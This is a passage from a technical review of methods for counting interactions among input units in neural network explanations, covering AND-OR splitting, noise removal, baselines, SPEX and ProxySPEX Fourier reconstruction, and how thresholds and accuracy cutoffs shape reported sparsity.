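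Boundaries also matter in another of their results. Many documents in the dataset carry an identification code that reveals their type, and networks learn to rely on it. LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region in 15 of 60 documents. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions in only 5 of these 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. Telnoff and colleagues explain that SLIC tends to merge the small code with the blank paper around it. They chose the 15 documents by the text-box ranking, which favors text boxes, but this selection alone can't explain an average drop from first place to about 39th in 10 of them.

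The R² column also gives indirect evidence about interactions. A network gives the same output whenever the same regions are masked, so the variance that a sum of separate effects can't reproduce comes largely from regions acting together. This unexplained variance is about 44 percent of the total with text boxes and 78 percent with SLIC. LIME explained probabilities here, and the figures might differ for log-odds. LIME also gives more weight to lightly masked images, so the figures reflect those images more than heavily masked ones. The figures suggest that redrawing the regions can change how much of one network's output appears as interaction, but they don't show how many interactions are involved.

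## Settings chosen to make interactions sparse: AND-OR splitting, noise removal and baselines

Researchers choose some settings specifically to keep the list of interactions short, whereas thresholds and input units affect the count even when no one intends it. They allow OR interactions, adjust the network's scores slightly to remove noise, and look for baseline values that leave few strong effects. There are sensible reasons for each choice, but together they mean that some studies report few interactions after choosing settings that minimize the number.

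### OR interactions

To illustrate OR interactions, which need only one visible unit from a set, Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, a short technical note, give the example of a review that calls a film both boring and disappointing. Either word is enough to make the tone negative. For a nonempty set S, the size of the effect is

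I_or(S) = −Σ over L ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|L|) · v(N \ L)

where N is the set of all units and v(N \ L) is the score when only the units in L are masked. The AND formula starts from the fully masked input and unmasks units, while this one starts from the full input and masks them. Ren, Gao and colleagues point out that an OR interaction is simply an AND interaction with the masked and unmasked states swapped.

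Suppose a network's score is 1 when at least one of five units is visible and 0 otherwise. This is a single OR interaction, but expressing it with AND interactions alone takes 31. To see this, write each unit as x, equal to 1 when visible and 0 when masked. The score is then 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)(1 − x₃)(1 − x₄)(1 − x₅), which multiplies out to 31 terms. Each of the five single units has an effect of 1, each of the ten pairs −1, each of the ten triples 1, each of the five sets of four −1, and the full set 1. All 31 are equally strong, so they all pass any relative threshold below 100 percent. Likewise, expressing an AND relation among five units with OR interactions alone would take 31 of them.

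Researchers can thus reduce the count from 31 to 1 by allowing OR interactions as well as AND interactions. This is a good argument for allowing them, since 31 effects of alternating sign describe "any of these five" poorly. But it also means one can't compare a count of AND interactions with a count of both types.

### Searching for the sparsest split

With both types available, researchers must decide how much of each score to explain with AND effects and how much with OR effects. Li and Zhang write the two parts as

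v_and(T) = ½ · v(T) + p(T) and v_or(T) = ½ · v(T) − p(T)

where p(T) can be any number. There is one p for each masked version of the input, so ten units give 1,024 of them. The AND formula applied to the first part and the OR formula applied to the second yield 2,048 effects. These add up to the right score on every masked input whatever the values of p, so exact reconstruction again says nothing about the network.

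The procedure starts with every p at zero and adjusts them to minimize the sum of the absolute values of all the effects. Lasso regression uses the same penalty because it tends to push many values to exactly zero. The sum is a stand-in for the number of interactions, which is much harder to minimize directly.

Some of the zeros would appear for any function. With 1,024 free values, there is always a best split in which at least 1,024 of the 2,048 effects are exactly zero, even if the scores are random numbers. A count given as a share of 2,048 candidates should therefore be compared with a maximum of 50 percent.

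Li and Zhang's note contains no experiments, so it has no counts from before and after the search. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) plot three curves of interaction strength in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*: one for AND effects alone, one for the sparsest split and one for their own method. They list every AND effect twice to make the curves equally long. They describe their method as sparser than AND effects alone and slightly less sparse than the sparsest split, but they don't give the number of interactions for any curve.

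### Equally sparse splits with different interactions

The search often has no unique answer. Suppose "moving" and "funny" each add 1 to a review's score. These scores can be described as two separate effects of 1, or as an OR interaction of 1 between the words plus an AND interaction of 1, since one visible word activates only the OR effect and two activate both. The absolute effects add up to 2 in either description, so the search does not favor the one without interactions.

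Single units are also ambiguous, because "all of one unit" and "any of one unit" mean the same thing. A network that only adds up a fixed amount for each of ten units has ten effects. The search starts with half of each effect in the AND part and half in the OR part. The sum is already as small as it can be, so the split does not change, and the list contains 20 effects.

The phrase "not very good" from the earlier example also has many best splits. The table compares three of them with the original AND effects. It lists each single-unit effect once instead of dividing it between AND and OR.

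| | AND effects only | Split A | Split B | Split C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | −0.5 | −0.6 | −1.6 | −2.5 |
| very | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| good | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| not AND very | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| not AND good | −3.0 | −2.9 | −1.9 | −1.0 |
| very AND good | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| not AND very AND good | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not OR good | not allowed | 0 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| not OR very OR good | not allowed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
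| Sum of absolute effects | 6.5 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Salient at 5 percent | 5 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

Each split reproduces all eight scores exactly, and no split has a sum below 6.3. But the count at the 5 percent threshold is four in splits A and C and seven in split B, where the strongest effect is only 1.9, so two effects of 0.1 just pass. The splits also explain the scores differently. In split A, "good" has a strong positive effect that "not" overrides, whereas in split C, "good" has no effect of its own and "not" has the strongest single effect.

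Chen and colleagues discuss the same problem with a function of five units, x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + (x₄ OR x₅), which has four interactions if OR is allowed and six if it isn't. To measure how much the search depends on its starting values, they trained two versions of the language model BERT to judge the tone of film reviews, ran the search twice on each with different random starting values of p, and compared the 100 strongest interactions of each type. The two runs shared 10.9 percent of the AND interactions and 16.2 percent of the OR interactions in the smaller model, and 17.8 and 20.9 percent in the larger one.

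These overlaps are very low. Ten units give 1,024 possible sets, and two random selections of 100 would share about 10 percent. A list of 100 includes many weak effects, whose ranking could easily change, but Chen and colleagues also show a sentence whose five strongest interactions differ between runs.

They attribute the differences to local minima, meaning solutions that small changes can't improve although a better one exists elsewhere. However, the sum of absolute effects is a convex function of the values of p, so it has no such minima. The two runs must either have reached different solutions with the same sum, as in the table, or have stopped before reaching the smallest sum. If they stopped early, the effects would still contain part of the random starting values. A longer search would help only in this second case.

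### Interactions shared between networks

Chen and colleagues respond by searching for splits that produce the same interactions in several networks. They reason that a shared interaction is more likely to reflect the task than one found in a single network, which may be a quirk of that network. For each set of units, their search penalizes only the strongest effect among the networks, so once one network has a strong interaction for a set, the others can have it too without adding to this penalty. A smaller penalty on all effects keeps the search from hiding strong interactions among many weak ones.

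In one example sentence, the method found 25 shared interactions among the 50 strongest in each of the two BERT models. Searching for the sparsest split in each model separately gave 16. Two random selections of 50 from 2,048 candidates would share about one, so 16 is good evidence that the models have something in common. The increase from 16 to 25 is weaker evidence because the method favors shared interactions. One could test whether the additional nine reflect the task by applying the method to networks trained for unrelated tasks and counting the shared interactions it produces.

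Chen and colleagues report similar improvements for LLaMA and OPT-1.3B, and for two image networks trained to recognize the digit 3. The shared interactions help researchers choose a split, but they don't determine how many interactions one network has, because that network's list now depends on which other network the researchers paired it with.

### How small irregularities grow with order

A second difficulty arises with interactions among many units. An AND effect of order k is a signed sum of 2^k scores. If each score contains an independent error with variance σ², the errors don't cancel, and the variance of the effect is

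2^k · σ²

The typical error is the square root of this, which is 1.4σ for one unit, 5.7σ for five and 32σ for ten. Chen and colleagues prove the formula for AND effects and note that it also holds for OR effects. The Fourier transform avoids this growth because each of its coefficients weights all the scores equally.

Small errors can therefore produce most of the interactions counted. If a network has ten units and its strongest interaction has an effect of 1, independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 in its scores would by themselves produce about 380 salient interactions at the 5 percent threshold. Nearly all of these would be among three or more units. Errors a tenth as large would typically produce none.

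To deal with this, researchers let the search adjust each score slightly, again in whatever way most reduces the sum of absolute effects. They limit the adjustment to a percentage of the difference between the scores of the fully visible and fully masked inputs. Li and Zhang suggest 5 percent, Ren, Gao and colleagues use 4 percent, and Chen and colleagues use 2 percent. Ren, Gao and colleagues' averages of about 29 to 51 interactions for three language models come from scores adjusted within their 4 percent limit. They don't report the averages without the adjustment.

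The 4 percent limit applies to each score, so an effect that combines many scores can change by much more. An effect of order 5 combines 32 scores, so the adjustments can change it by up to 32 × 0.04 = 1.28 times the total output change. They can't do this to every effect at once, because each score contributes to many effects. Even in the three-word phrase "not very good", where the total change is 0.9 and each score can move by 0.036, the adjustments can shrink the effect of {not, very} from −0.2 to below the 5 percent threshold of 0.15 in magnitude.

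"Noise" is also a slightly misleading word here, because a trained network gives the same output, apart from rounding, every time it receives the same masked input. The search therefore removes part of the function the network computes, namely small irregular differences between its responses to masked inputs. Leaving them out is reasonable if the aim is to describe the output to within 4 percent. The count then describes an approximation of the output, so the limit on the adjustments belongs next to the threshold whenever researchers report the count.

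### Are the effects below the threshold really zero?

Ren, Gao and colleagues defend their 5 percent threshold by arguing that nearly all weak effects are exactly zero, in which case the choice of threshold would hardly matter. An effect of order k adds and subtracts 2^k scores, most of them far from zero. These scores, they say, cancel completely unless the network has learned an AND relation among the units, in which case the effect is considerable. A tiny nonzero effect would require the scores to cancel almost perfectly by coincidence, which they consider unrealistic for a trained network.

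Tiny effects can also arise without a coincidence. Suppose a network's score is e^(0.1m), where m is the number of visible units out of ten. The score rises smoothly, by about 10.5 percent with each unit. Each single unit then has an effect of 0.105, each pair 0.105², or 0.011, and each triple 0.105³, or 0.0012. Adding a unit to a group makes the effect about ten times smaller, but none of the 1,023 effects is zero. The count is 10 at a threshold of 15 percent, 55 at 5 percent and 175 at 1 percent. Any network whose output curves gently as more units become visible will have some effects of this kind.

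The argument also assumes that the network adds no random noise to its output, as Ren, Gao and colleagues say. Yet they removed noise before counting, which would have been unnecessary if the weak effects had already been zero. The search that minimizes the sum of absolute effects may itself reduce many weak effects to zero.

They also write that the strengths of most interactions below the threshold fell roughly exponentially, so the curves show a gradual tail rather than a set of zeros.

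A weaker version of the defence holds. When a network ignores a unit, every effect that includes the unit is zero, and so is the effect of any group of units whose contributions just add up. Many of the 1,024 effects on a real input may be close to zero for these reasons. Researchers could measure how many, for example by reporting the share of effects below 1 percent or 0.1 percent of the strongest effect before any noise removal.

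### Baselines that leave few interactions

Sparsity can also guide the choice of baseline values. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, define the best baseline as the one that leaves the fewest salient interactions. They reason that masking a unit should remove everything the unit contributes and add nothing new. A poor baseline fails to do this. For example, blurring a bird's forehead may leave enough of it visible that part of the effect of {forehead, eyes, beak} remains, and the formula then assigns that part to {eyes, beak}.

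They illustrate the problem with the function w · (x − 2)(y − 3) for an input with x = 3 and y = 4, which gives a score of w. With baselines of 2 for x and 3 for y, masking either unit makes the score zero, so the only interaction is {x, y}, with an effect of w. With a baseline of 1 for both, the effects are different.

| Set | Effect with baselines 2 and 3 | Effect with baselines 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
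| empty set | 0 | 2w |
| {x} | 0 | −4w |
| {y} | 0 | −3w |
| {x, y} | w | 6w |

The right-hand column also adds up to w, but the number of interactions, excluding the empty set, has risen from one to three, and the pair's effect is six times the score. Ren, Zhou and colleagues prove that using wrong baselines for m units can turn one interaction of this product form into as many as 2^m.

Finding the baseline with the fewest interactions would mean computing every effect for every candidate value. Baselines are instead chosen to keep low-order effects (those among few units) weak, because wrong baselines break one interaction among many units into many interactions among fewer. This reasoning is in some tension with the argument for sparsity by Ren, Gao and colleagues, who regard interactions among very many units as a sign of overfitting.

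To test the search, Ren, Zhou and colleagues generated 100 functions for which they could work out the right baselines. The search recovered about 98 percent of the baseline values, whatever its starting point. On functions from an earlier study, it recovered 87 to 92 percent. In both tests the right baseline was the value that switches an interaction off, so the results show that the search finds the simplest description when there is one, but not that the simplest description is the right one for a photograph or a sentence.

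The researchers also compared baselines on 20 handwritten digits and 20 small color photographs. They masked random parts of each image and measured the total strength of the interactions that remained or newly appeared, after subtracting the strength found in white noise. As a share of the original image's total, this strength was 1.17 for digits masked with zeros, 0.30 with average values and 0.22 with learned baselines. For the photographs, the shares were 0.66, 0.80 and 0.12. The learned baselines had an advantage because they were learned by minimizing a closely related quantity. That does not explain the large gap between the two standard baselines. Zeros were much worse than averages for the digits but somewhat better for the photographs, so neither was the better choice for both.

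### Can a minimized quantity be evidence of sparsity?

The researchers justify these searches by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Chen and colleagues write that the sparsest explanation is usually considered the most faithful one. This argument has some merit. In the five-unit OR, one interaction replaces 31 effects, which is a real simplification even though allowing OR interactions adds a little complexity. Naming one of 2,048 interactions takes 11 bits, one more than naming one of 1,024 sets.

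But how simple a function looks depends on which types of interaction are permitted. The odd-or-even function, which has 1,023 AND interactions among ten units, would have only one interaction if "an odd number of these units are present" were also a permitted type. Researchers leave this type out because it seems unnatural for a network to learn. That judgment is plausible, but it doesn't follow from Occam's razor.

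The more serious objection is that a small count means little if the procedure was designed to make it small. This applies to a count above a threshold unless researchers also report how well the counted interactions fit the scores before any adjustment. A search can find a shorter description of almost any function, but 50 effects can't exactly reproduce 1,024 unrelated scores, however the split is chosen. If a list of 50 closely matches the network's original scores on all masked inputs, the network's output is simple in that respect, regardless of how the list was found. Chen and colleagues plotted the match between salient interactions and BERT's real outputs for 15-token sentences, with every token as a unit, and describe it as good.

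A control would show how much of the sparsity the search produces by itself. The easiest control replaces the network's scores with independent random numbers. With ten units and AND effects only, roughly 650 of the 1,023 nonempty sets would then exceed 5 percent of the strongest effect. The language-model averages are more than ten times lower, so thresholds alone can't explain them. But this is a weak test, because almost any network, unlike random numbers, responds similarly to similar inputs.

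An untrained network with the same architecture would be a better control. It has the same smoothness but has learned nothing, so a similar count before and after training would mean that few interactions are not evidence of learned concepts. Both networks would need the same units, baselines, limits on adjustment and split search. Li and Zhang, Chen and colleagues, and Ren, Gao and colleagues report no such comparison in these papers. The closest experiment is by Ren, Zhou and colleagues, who found far fewer salient interactions in white noise than in normal images. That experiment changed the input but kept the trained network. It shows that a short list can also mean that the network responded to little in the input.

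Another control would need no further network runs. One could shuffle the scores already computed for a sentence among the masked versions with the same number of visible words, then repeat the search. Shuffling destroys the information about which words matter but preserves the average score at each number of visible words. The theorem of Ren, Gao and colleagues explains sparsity largely through these averages, so the comparison would also test the theorem. If the shuffled scores produced many more interactions than the real ones, the sparsity would have to come from something the averages don't capture.

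## Counting by how well the output is reconstructed: SPEX and ProxySPEX

Researchers can avoid a strength threshold by counting how many terms it takes to predict the network's output on new masked inputs. A group at the University of California, Berkeley built two methods on this idea, SPEX (short for Spectral Explainer) and ProxySPEX, a successor that needs less computation. Both handle inputs with hundreds of units, so researchers don't have to pick ten words by hand. But the terms they divide the output into are not AND and OR interactions, so their counts can't be compared with counts of those interactions.

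### What R² measures

The accuracy of a list of terms is

R² = 1 − Σ (v̂(T) − v(T))² / Σ (v(T) − v̄)²

where v(T) is the network's score when the units in T are unmasked, v̂(T) is the score the listed terms predict, v̄ is the average score, and both sums run over masked versions of the input. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a list that does no better than always guessing the average. It is negative for a list that does worse. Even an R² of 0.9 leaves a typical error of 32 percent of the scores' standard deviation.

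A relative threshold compares each effect with the strongest one, so it doesn't measure how much the discarded effects add up to. R² does, and it doesn't change when someone adds a unit that has no effect on the network's output. But as with a relative threshold, one dominant effect can shorten the list of retained effects even when the other effects stay the same, because R² measures error as a share of the total variance.

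### The Fourier terms

*SPEX* uses the Fourier transform for functions of units that are either masked or unmasked. Each term belongs to a set of units S and depends only on whether the number of unmasked units in S is even or odd:

v(T) = Σ over S of (−1)^|S∩T| · F(S)

The coefficient F(S) is the average of (−1)^|S∩T| · v(T) over all 2^n masked versions, so the coefficient of the empty set is the average score.

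These terms are orthogonal, meaning the product of any two different terms averages to zero over all masked versions. Each term therefore accounts for its own share of the variance, F(S)², and the shares add up. The best list of k terms is the k strongest. AND effects don't have this property, as the phrase "not very good" from the first section shows. The table adds terms from strongest to weakest, always including the constant for the empty set.

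| Terms kept | R² with AND effects | R² with Fourier terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.26 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.985 |
| 5 | 0.995 | 0.999 |

Used alone, the strongest AND effect, −3.0 for {not, good}, gives worse predictions than using no effects at all, because it mostly counteracts the 2.0 for "good", which isn't on the list yet. Adding the fifth effect, {not, very}, also makes the predictions slightly worse, so the list of five interactions at the 5 percent threshold fits slightly less well than the list of four at 10 percent. Which kind of term gives the shorter list depends on the accuracy required. An R² of 0.90 takes two AND effects or three Fourier terms, while 0.95 takes four AND effects or three Fourier terms.

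The Berkeley group chose Fourier terms mainly because small errors in the scores stay small. With ten units, independent errors of 0.01 in the scores shrink to about 0.0003 in a Fourier coefficient, but errors in AND effects grow with the order of the effect. According to *SPEX*, this growth made an earlier algorithm for AND effects fail in practice.

### One AND interaction can be 32 Fourier terms

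Write x for a unit, equal to 1 when unmasked and 0 when masked, and let z = 1 − 2x, which is the Fourier term for that unit. Then x = (1 − z)/2, and an AND interaction between two units becomes

x₁x₂ = ¼ (1 − z₁ − z₂ + z₁z₂)

One interaction has become four equally strong terms. In general, an AND interaction among d units becomes 2^d terms, each with a size of 1/2^d. For five units, that gives the constant and 31 other equally strong terms, so reaching an R² of 0.9 takes 28 of the 31.

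An OR interaction among five units also has 31 such terms. Both types thus need the same number of Fourier terms, and nobody has to decide how to split the scores between AND and OR, but both lists are long. The odd-or-even function, by contrast, needs only one Fourier term besides the constant.

*Learning Set Functions that are Sparse in Non-Orthogonal Fourier Bases* (Wendler, Amrollahi and colleagues, 2020) generalizes the OR example. A function that equals 1 when any of n items is present, and 0 otherwise, takes two terms in a basis equivalent to OR interactions and all 2^n in the parity basis that SPEX uses. In a less artificial case, modeling how much auction bidders would pay for bundles of goods, the OR-like basis needed half as many terms as the parity basis.

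A list of about 100 Fourier terms could therefore mean three AND interactions among five units each, which give 93 terms, plus a few single words. It could equally mean 100 words that don't interact at all. Researchers can convert the coefficients into AND effects with

I(S) = (−2)^|S| · Σ over T ⊇ S of F(T)

but *SPEX* gives its counts in Fourier terms.

Orders are easier to compare between the two systems than counts. An AND interaction among three units can be written as a weighted sum of Fourier terms with at most three units each, and vice versa. The best R² reachable with terms up to a given order is therefore the same in both systems.

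### Results for reviews and questions

The evaluation in *SPEX* used three text datasets. For 160 film reviews, the units were words, and the output score was the value that a small classifier, DistilBERT, gave to the positive class before conversion to a probability. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered 100 questions from each of the other two datasets, DROP and HotpotQA, and the score measured how likely the model was to produce its original answer. The units were words in DROP, which requires steps such as counting or adding facts from a paragraph, and sentences in HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles.

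The researchers computed R² on 10,000 random masks per input and averaged it over inputs. The last column shows a fit that adds up only one effect per unit, its Banzhaf value.

| Text and number of units | Fourier terms kept | R² of SPEX | R² without interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 150 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Reviews, 128–255 words | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
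| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 77 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 36 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

In long reviews, a list with fewer terms than the review has words still predicts the output clearly better than one effect for every word, which supports the idea of sparsity. But for DROP, the lists leave more than 40 percent of the variance unexplained in both groups shown, so 77 and 36 are the numbers of terms the method found, not the numbers needed to describe the model.

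The same applies to the downward trend in the reviews. SPEX kept 370 terms for a review of ten words and only 82 for one of a thousand, though the longer review is hardly simpler. R² also falls from 1.00 to 0.71 as the reviews get longer, so the shorter lists of terms are less complete. The perfect score for the shortest reviews also needs a caveat, because hardly any of the test masks can have been new. An input of 11 words has only 2,048 masked versions, and SPEX ran the model 16,128 times.

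The paper also points out that the lists contain a tiny share of the possible terms, about 4 × 10⁻³⁰² for the longest reviews. We can learn little about the model from this share, because even a list of a trillion terms would contain less than 10⁻²⁹⁰ of the possible terms.

The improvement in fit as higher-order terms are added is more informative. The same researchers ran regressions that included every term up to a fixed order, which is feasible for short inputs. In reviews of 8 to 15 words, single words gave an R² of 0.84, adding pairs raised it to 0.96, and adding triples raised it to 0.99. In HotpotQA questions with 8 to 15 sentences, single sentences gave 0.38, adding pairs raised it to 0.63, triples to 0.77, and sets of four to 0.84. So sentences interacted far more in this task than words did in the reviews. The models and output scores also differed, so the gap may not be due entirely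 to the units or the task.

The only image result is a case study. The researchers divided a photograph of a dog with a basketball into a 6 by 8 grid, blurred the masked patches, and listed the strongest interactions behind a model's caption, but did not give an R².

### What limits the length of a SPEX list

The search restricts how many terms SPEX can find. It chooses its masks so that the model's outputs sort all 2^n terms into 256 groups, and it repeats the sorting three times with different groups. When one term dominates its group, the algorithm can identify it and subtract it from the other groups, which may expose further terms. The more strong terms there are, the more often they fall into the same group and make each other harder to identify. With these settings, SPEX can hardly find more than several hundred terms. In long inputs, each group also contains more weak terms. These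 act as noise, which may be why the lists get shorter.

*SPEX* also restricts the order of interactions, which is the number of units in a term. It identifies the units in a dominant term with an error-correcting code, the kind that repairs damaged messages in digital communication. The code is guaranteed to succeed only if the number of units in the term plus the number of misread signs is at most five, so a five-unit term is guaranteed only if no signs are misread. *SPEX* uses this limit because the important terms usually had fewer than five units, but the limit would also tend to make the search miss larger terms.

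### ProxySPEX and the figure of 200 terms

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of model runs by a factor of about ten. They run the language model on random masks and train a set of decision trees to predict its scores. Then they extract the Fourier terms from the trees and keep the largest. Each split in a tree depends on whether a particular unit is visible, so a tree with three levels of splits can't contain a term with more than three units. They use cross-validation to choose between three levels, five levels and no limit.

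The tests used reviews and DROP paragraphs of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA questions with 64 to 128 sentences, and photographs with captions. Each photograph's 48 patches and the words of its caption made 60 to 85 units. R² was computed on 1,000 test masks per input. For the reviews and the captioned photographs, about 200 Fourier terms matched the accuracy of a much longer list.

However, that longer list comes from the trees, so 200 is the number of terms needed to reproduce what the trees learned, and it excludes anything they missed. *SPEX* kept about 100 terms for reviews of similar length, at an R² of 0.76. Both counts depend on the method as well as the classifier.

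Trees learn a high-order term most easily when its smaller subsets also have strong terms. Butler and colleagues checked whether language models meet this condition. They ran SPEX on 20 inputs from each of two tasks until R² exceeded 0.9, took the strongest terms, and removed one unit at a time from each term. More than 80 percent of the resulting smaller sets were also among the strongest. They conclude that interactions in language models are often hierarchical.

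But a single AND interaction among d units would produce the same pattern. It has 2^d Fourier terms, one for each subset of its units, all equally strong, so the measure would be 100 percent even if no smaller group had an AND effect of its own. The finding supports using trees, but it doesn't show that large AND interactions occur alongside smaller ones.

The method fails when this condition does not hold. On an artificial function with only ten terms, each involving a random set of five units, and no smaller terms, the trees predicted poorly. A count based on them would have been wrong even though the function is extremely sparse. Readers could at least see the problem from the low R², whereas counting interactions above a threshold provides no such check.

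### How the count grows with the accuracy demanded

A rule based on R² also needs a cutoff for how much accuracy is enough. Butler and colleagues shortened the SPEX lists that had reached an R² of 0.9, then added terms back one at a time. R² rose steadily, with no natural stopping point. Requiring 0.8 instead of 0.9 therefore gives a shorter list.

The best evidence on AND effects comes from an earlier paper by the same group, *Learning to Understand* (2024), in which Kang, Erginbas and colleagues computed all the effects for inputs with about 20 units. They used a breast cancer classifier and two language models, one for sentiment and one for multiple-choice questions. In all three cases, reaching an R² close to 1 took a few thousand AND effects. That is well under 1 percent of the roughly one million possible sets, so the functions are sparse by that standard, but it is far more than the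 few dozen interactions in the best-known counts. The two results don't contradict each other, because the best-known counts come from inputs with about half as many units, and some of them also allow OR interactions and remove noise. But the 2024 results make it doubtful that a few dozen AND effects would reproduce a network's output on 20 units as closely.

The definition of R² can also affect the result. Kang and colleagues divide the squared error by the sum of the squared scores, without first subtracting the average from the scores. If scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, guessing 3 every time gives an R² of 0.9 under this definition and 0 under the usual one. Kang and colleagues generally shift the scores to an average of zero, which makes the two definitions agree.

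Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, examined a version of ProxySPEX with an explicit accuracy rule, which keeps the fewest Fourier terms that account for 95 percent of the sum of squared coefficients in the trees. They compared the results with exact Shapley interactions, which extend the Shapley value to groups of units. Raising the cutoff toward 100 percent brought the estimates closer to those of their own method, which has no cutoff. On one dataset with 85 columns, however, even a cutoff of 99.9 percent discarded more than 48 percent of the terms and hardly improved the estimates.

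This can happen because an interaction effect adds up many Fourier coefficients, while R² adds up their squares. Suppose one coefficient is 1 and a thousand others are 0.001 each. The small ones contribute 0.1 percent of the sum of squares, but if they have the same sign, their sum is as large as the big one. A list can therefore predict the output almost perfectly and still give wrong values for individual interactions.

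### What a good average fit can miss

R² also depends on how researchers sample the masks. The tests of SPEX and ProxySPEX mask each unit half the time, so nearly all masked versions of a 200-word review leave 80 to 120 words visible. The sample almost never includes the full review, which is what people want explained.

Suppose a network with ten units gives a score of 1 when the first unit is visible and adds 4 when all ten are visible. A list containing only the first unit predicts 1 for the full input, but the network gives 5. The list's R² across all 1,024 masked versions is still 0.94, because only one version has all ten units visible. If each unit is instead visible 90 percent of the time, the full input makes up 35 percent of the sample, and the same list's R² drops to −0.39. With 20 units, a sample of 10,000 versions in which each unit is masked half the time would have about a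 1 percent chance of including the full input.

The poor results for Shapley values in the *SPEX* evaluation illustrate the same dependence. Their R² fell from 0.62 on the shortest group of reviews to −17.31 on the longest. Shapley values are meant to add up to the score of the full input, and the researchers note that they are not designed to predict the scores of half-masked versions.

Accurate reconstruction also doesn't show that the terms mean anything to a reader. On HotpotQA, SPEX's strongest interactions overlapped more than other methods' did with the sentences people had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the human annotations are a flat list, while SPEX outputs logical combinations. The overlap can confirm which sentences matter, but not how the model combines them.

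### Measures without a cutoff

Some measures of sparsity need neither a threshold nor a target accuracy. For the Gini index, which Hurley and Rickard recommend, one sorts the N absolute effects from smallest to largest, c₁ to c_N, and computes

G = 1 − 2 · Σ (c_k / Σc) · (N − k + ½) / N

The seven effects in "not very good" are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 2.0 and 3.0, which sum to 6.5. The weights (N − k + ½)/N fall from 6.5/7 for the smallest effect to 0.5/7 for the largest, and the Gini index G is 0.57. For the seven Fourier coefficients of the same scores, G is 0.53. The two values can be much further apart. For a single AND interaction among five units, G is 0.97 for the AND effects and 0 for the Fourier coefficients, because all 31 coefficients are equal in size.

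Another option is an effective number of interactions,

K_eff = (Σ I²)² / Σ I⁴

which equals k when k effects are equally strong and all others are zero. For "not very good" it is 1.9. Hurley and Rickard include the reciprocal of this number, called kurtosis, among their fifteen measures. It fails three of their six criteria, but unlike the Gini index it stays the same when someone adds a unit that the network ignores.

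The Gini index and the effective number can rank networks in opposite orders of sparsity. The earlier curve in which each effect is 10% weaker than the one before was sparser than the 1/rank curve by the Gini index, but it is less sparse by effective number, with 9.5 compared to 2.5 for the 1/rank curve.

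## Counts compared across layers, training and pruning

The measures so far describe one network in one state. Researchers also compare interactions between states, such as successive layers, early and late training, or before and after deleting some of the network's parameters, and report that the network has learned, forgotten or lost interactions. These comparisons need a cutoff that means the same thing in both states, but a cutoff tied to the network's own outputs usually moves when the network changes.

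### When the reference moves

As in the "not very good" example, a relative count can fall when only the strongest effect grows, and an absolute count can rise when every score doubles. In a comparison of two states of a network, the fall looks like forgetting and the rise looks like learning. Suppose a network has seven interactions on an input, with effects of 10, 4, 2, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3. If more training doubles only the strongest effect, a threshold set at 5 percent of that effect rises from 0.5 to 1, and three unchanged interactions are no longer counted. If training doubles all seven effects, the weakest rises to 0.6 and passes a fixed threshold of 0.5.

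Some studies use a third rule, which sets the threshold as a share of the output change. The output change is the average difference between the scores of the fully visible and fully masked inputs. In this example, it equals the sum of the seven effects.

| State of the network | Above 5% of the strongest effect | Above a fixed 0.5 | Above 3% of the output change |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 6 | 6 |
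| Only the strongest effect doubles | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| All effects double | 6 | 7 | 6 |

The problem with the third rule is that positive and negative effects offset each other in the output change. If the effects of 4 and 2 changed sign, the output change would shrink from 18.7 to 6.7 and the threshold from 0.56 to 0.20. The unchanged effect of 0.3 would then become salient.

A falling relative count can still be a fair measure of sparsity, but it does not show which interactions remain in the network. Adding up strengths instead of counting interactions reduces the problem, because the three interactions that drop out are half of the original list but only 13 percent of its total strength.

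### Layers

*Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* compares the interactions in successive layers. An inner layer produces many values instead of one score, so the researchers train a linear classifier on each layer's output and use the classifier's log-odds as v. They apply this method to three networks for MNIST digits and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, and to two BERT models for film reviews.

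For the final output, they report about 21.8 salient interactions per digit and 45.6 per photograph. The threshold is 5 percent of the strongest effect on any image in the sample. Li and Zhang's rule uses 5 percent of the strongest effect on each image, which is never higher, so it would give equal or higher counts. The number of input units also differs, with ten patches per digit and twelve per photograph. Counting both AND and OR interactions, but each single unit only once, gives 2,036 candidates for a digit and 8,178 for a photograph. Photographs therefore have about twice as many salient interactions as digits, but about half the share of candidates that are salient, 0.6 percent compared with 1.1 percent.

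To compare layers, the researchers switch to a threshold of 5 percent of the strongest effect in each layer. This cutoff changes with the strongest effect, which can distort the comparison. They reduce this risk by adding up the strengths of the interactions. For each interaction, the part shared by an inner layer and the final layer is the smaller of the two effects, if both have the same sign. The rest of the inner layer's effect is "forgotten". In most of the networks, the forgotten share first rises and then falls from layer to layer, which the researchers interpret as later layers removing redundant interactions.

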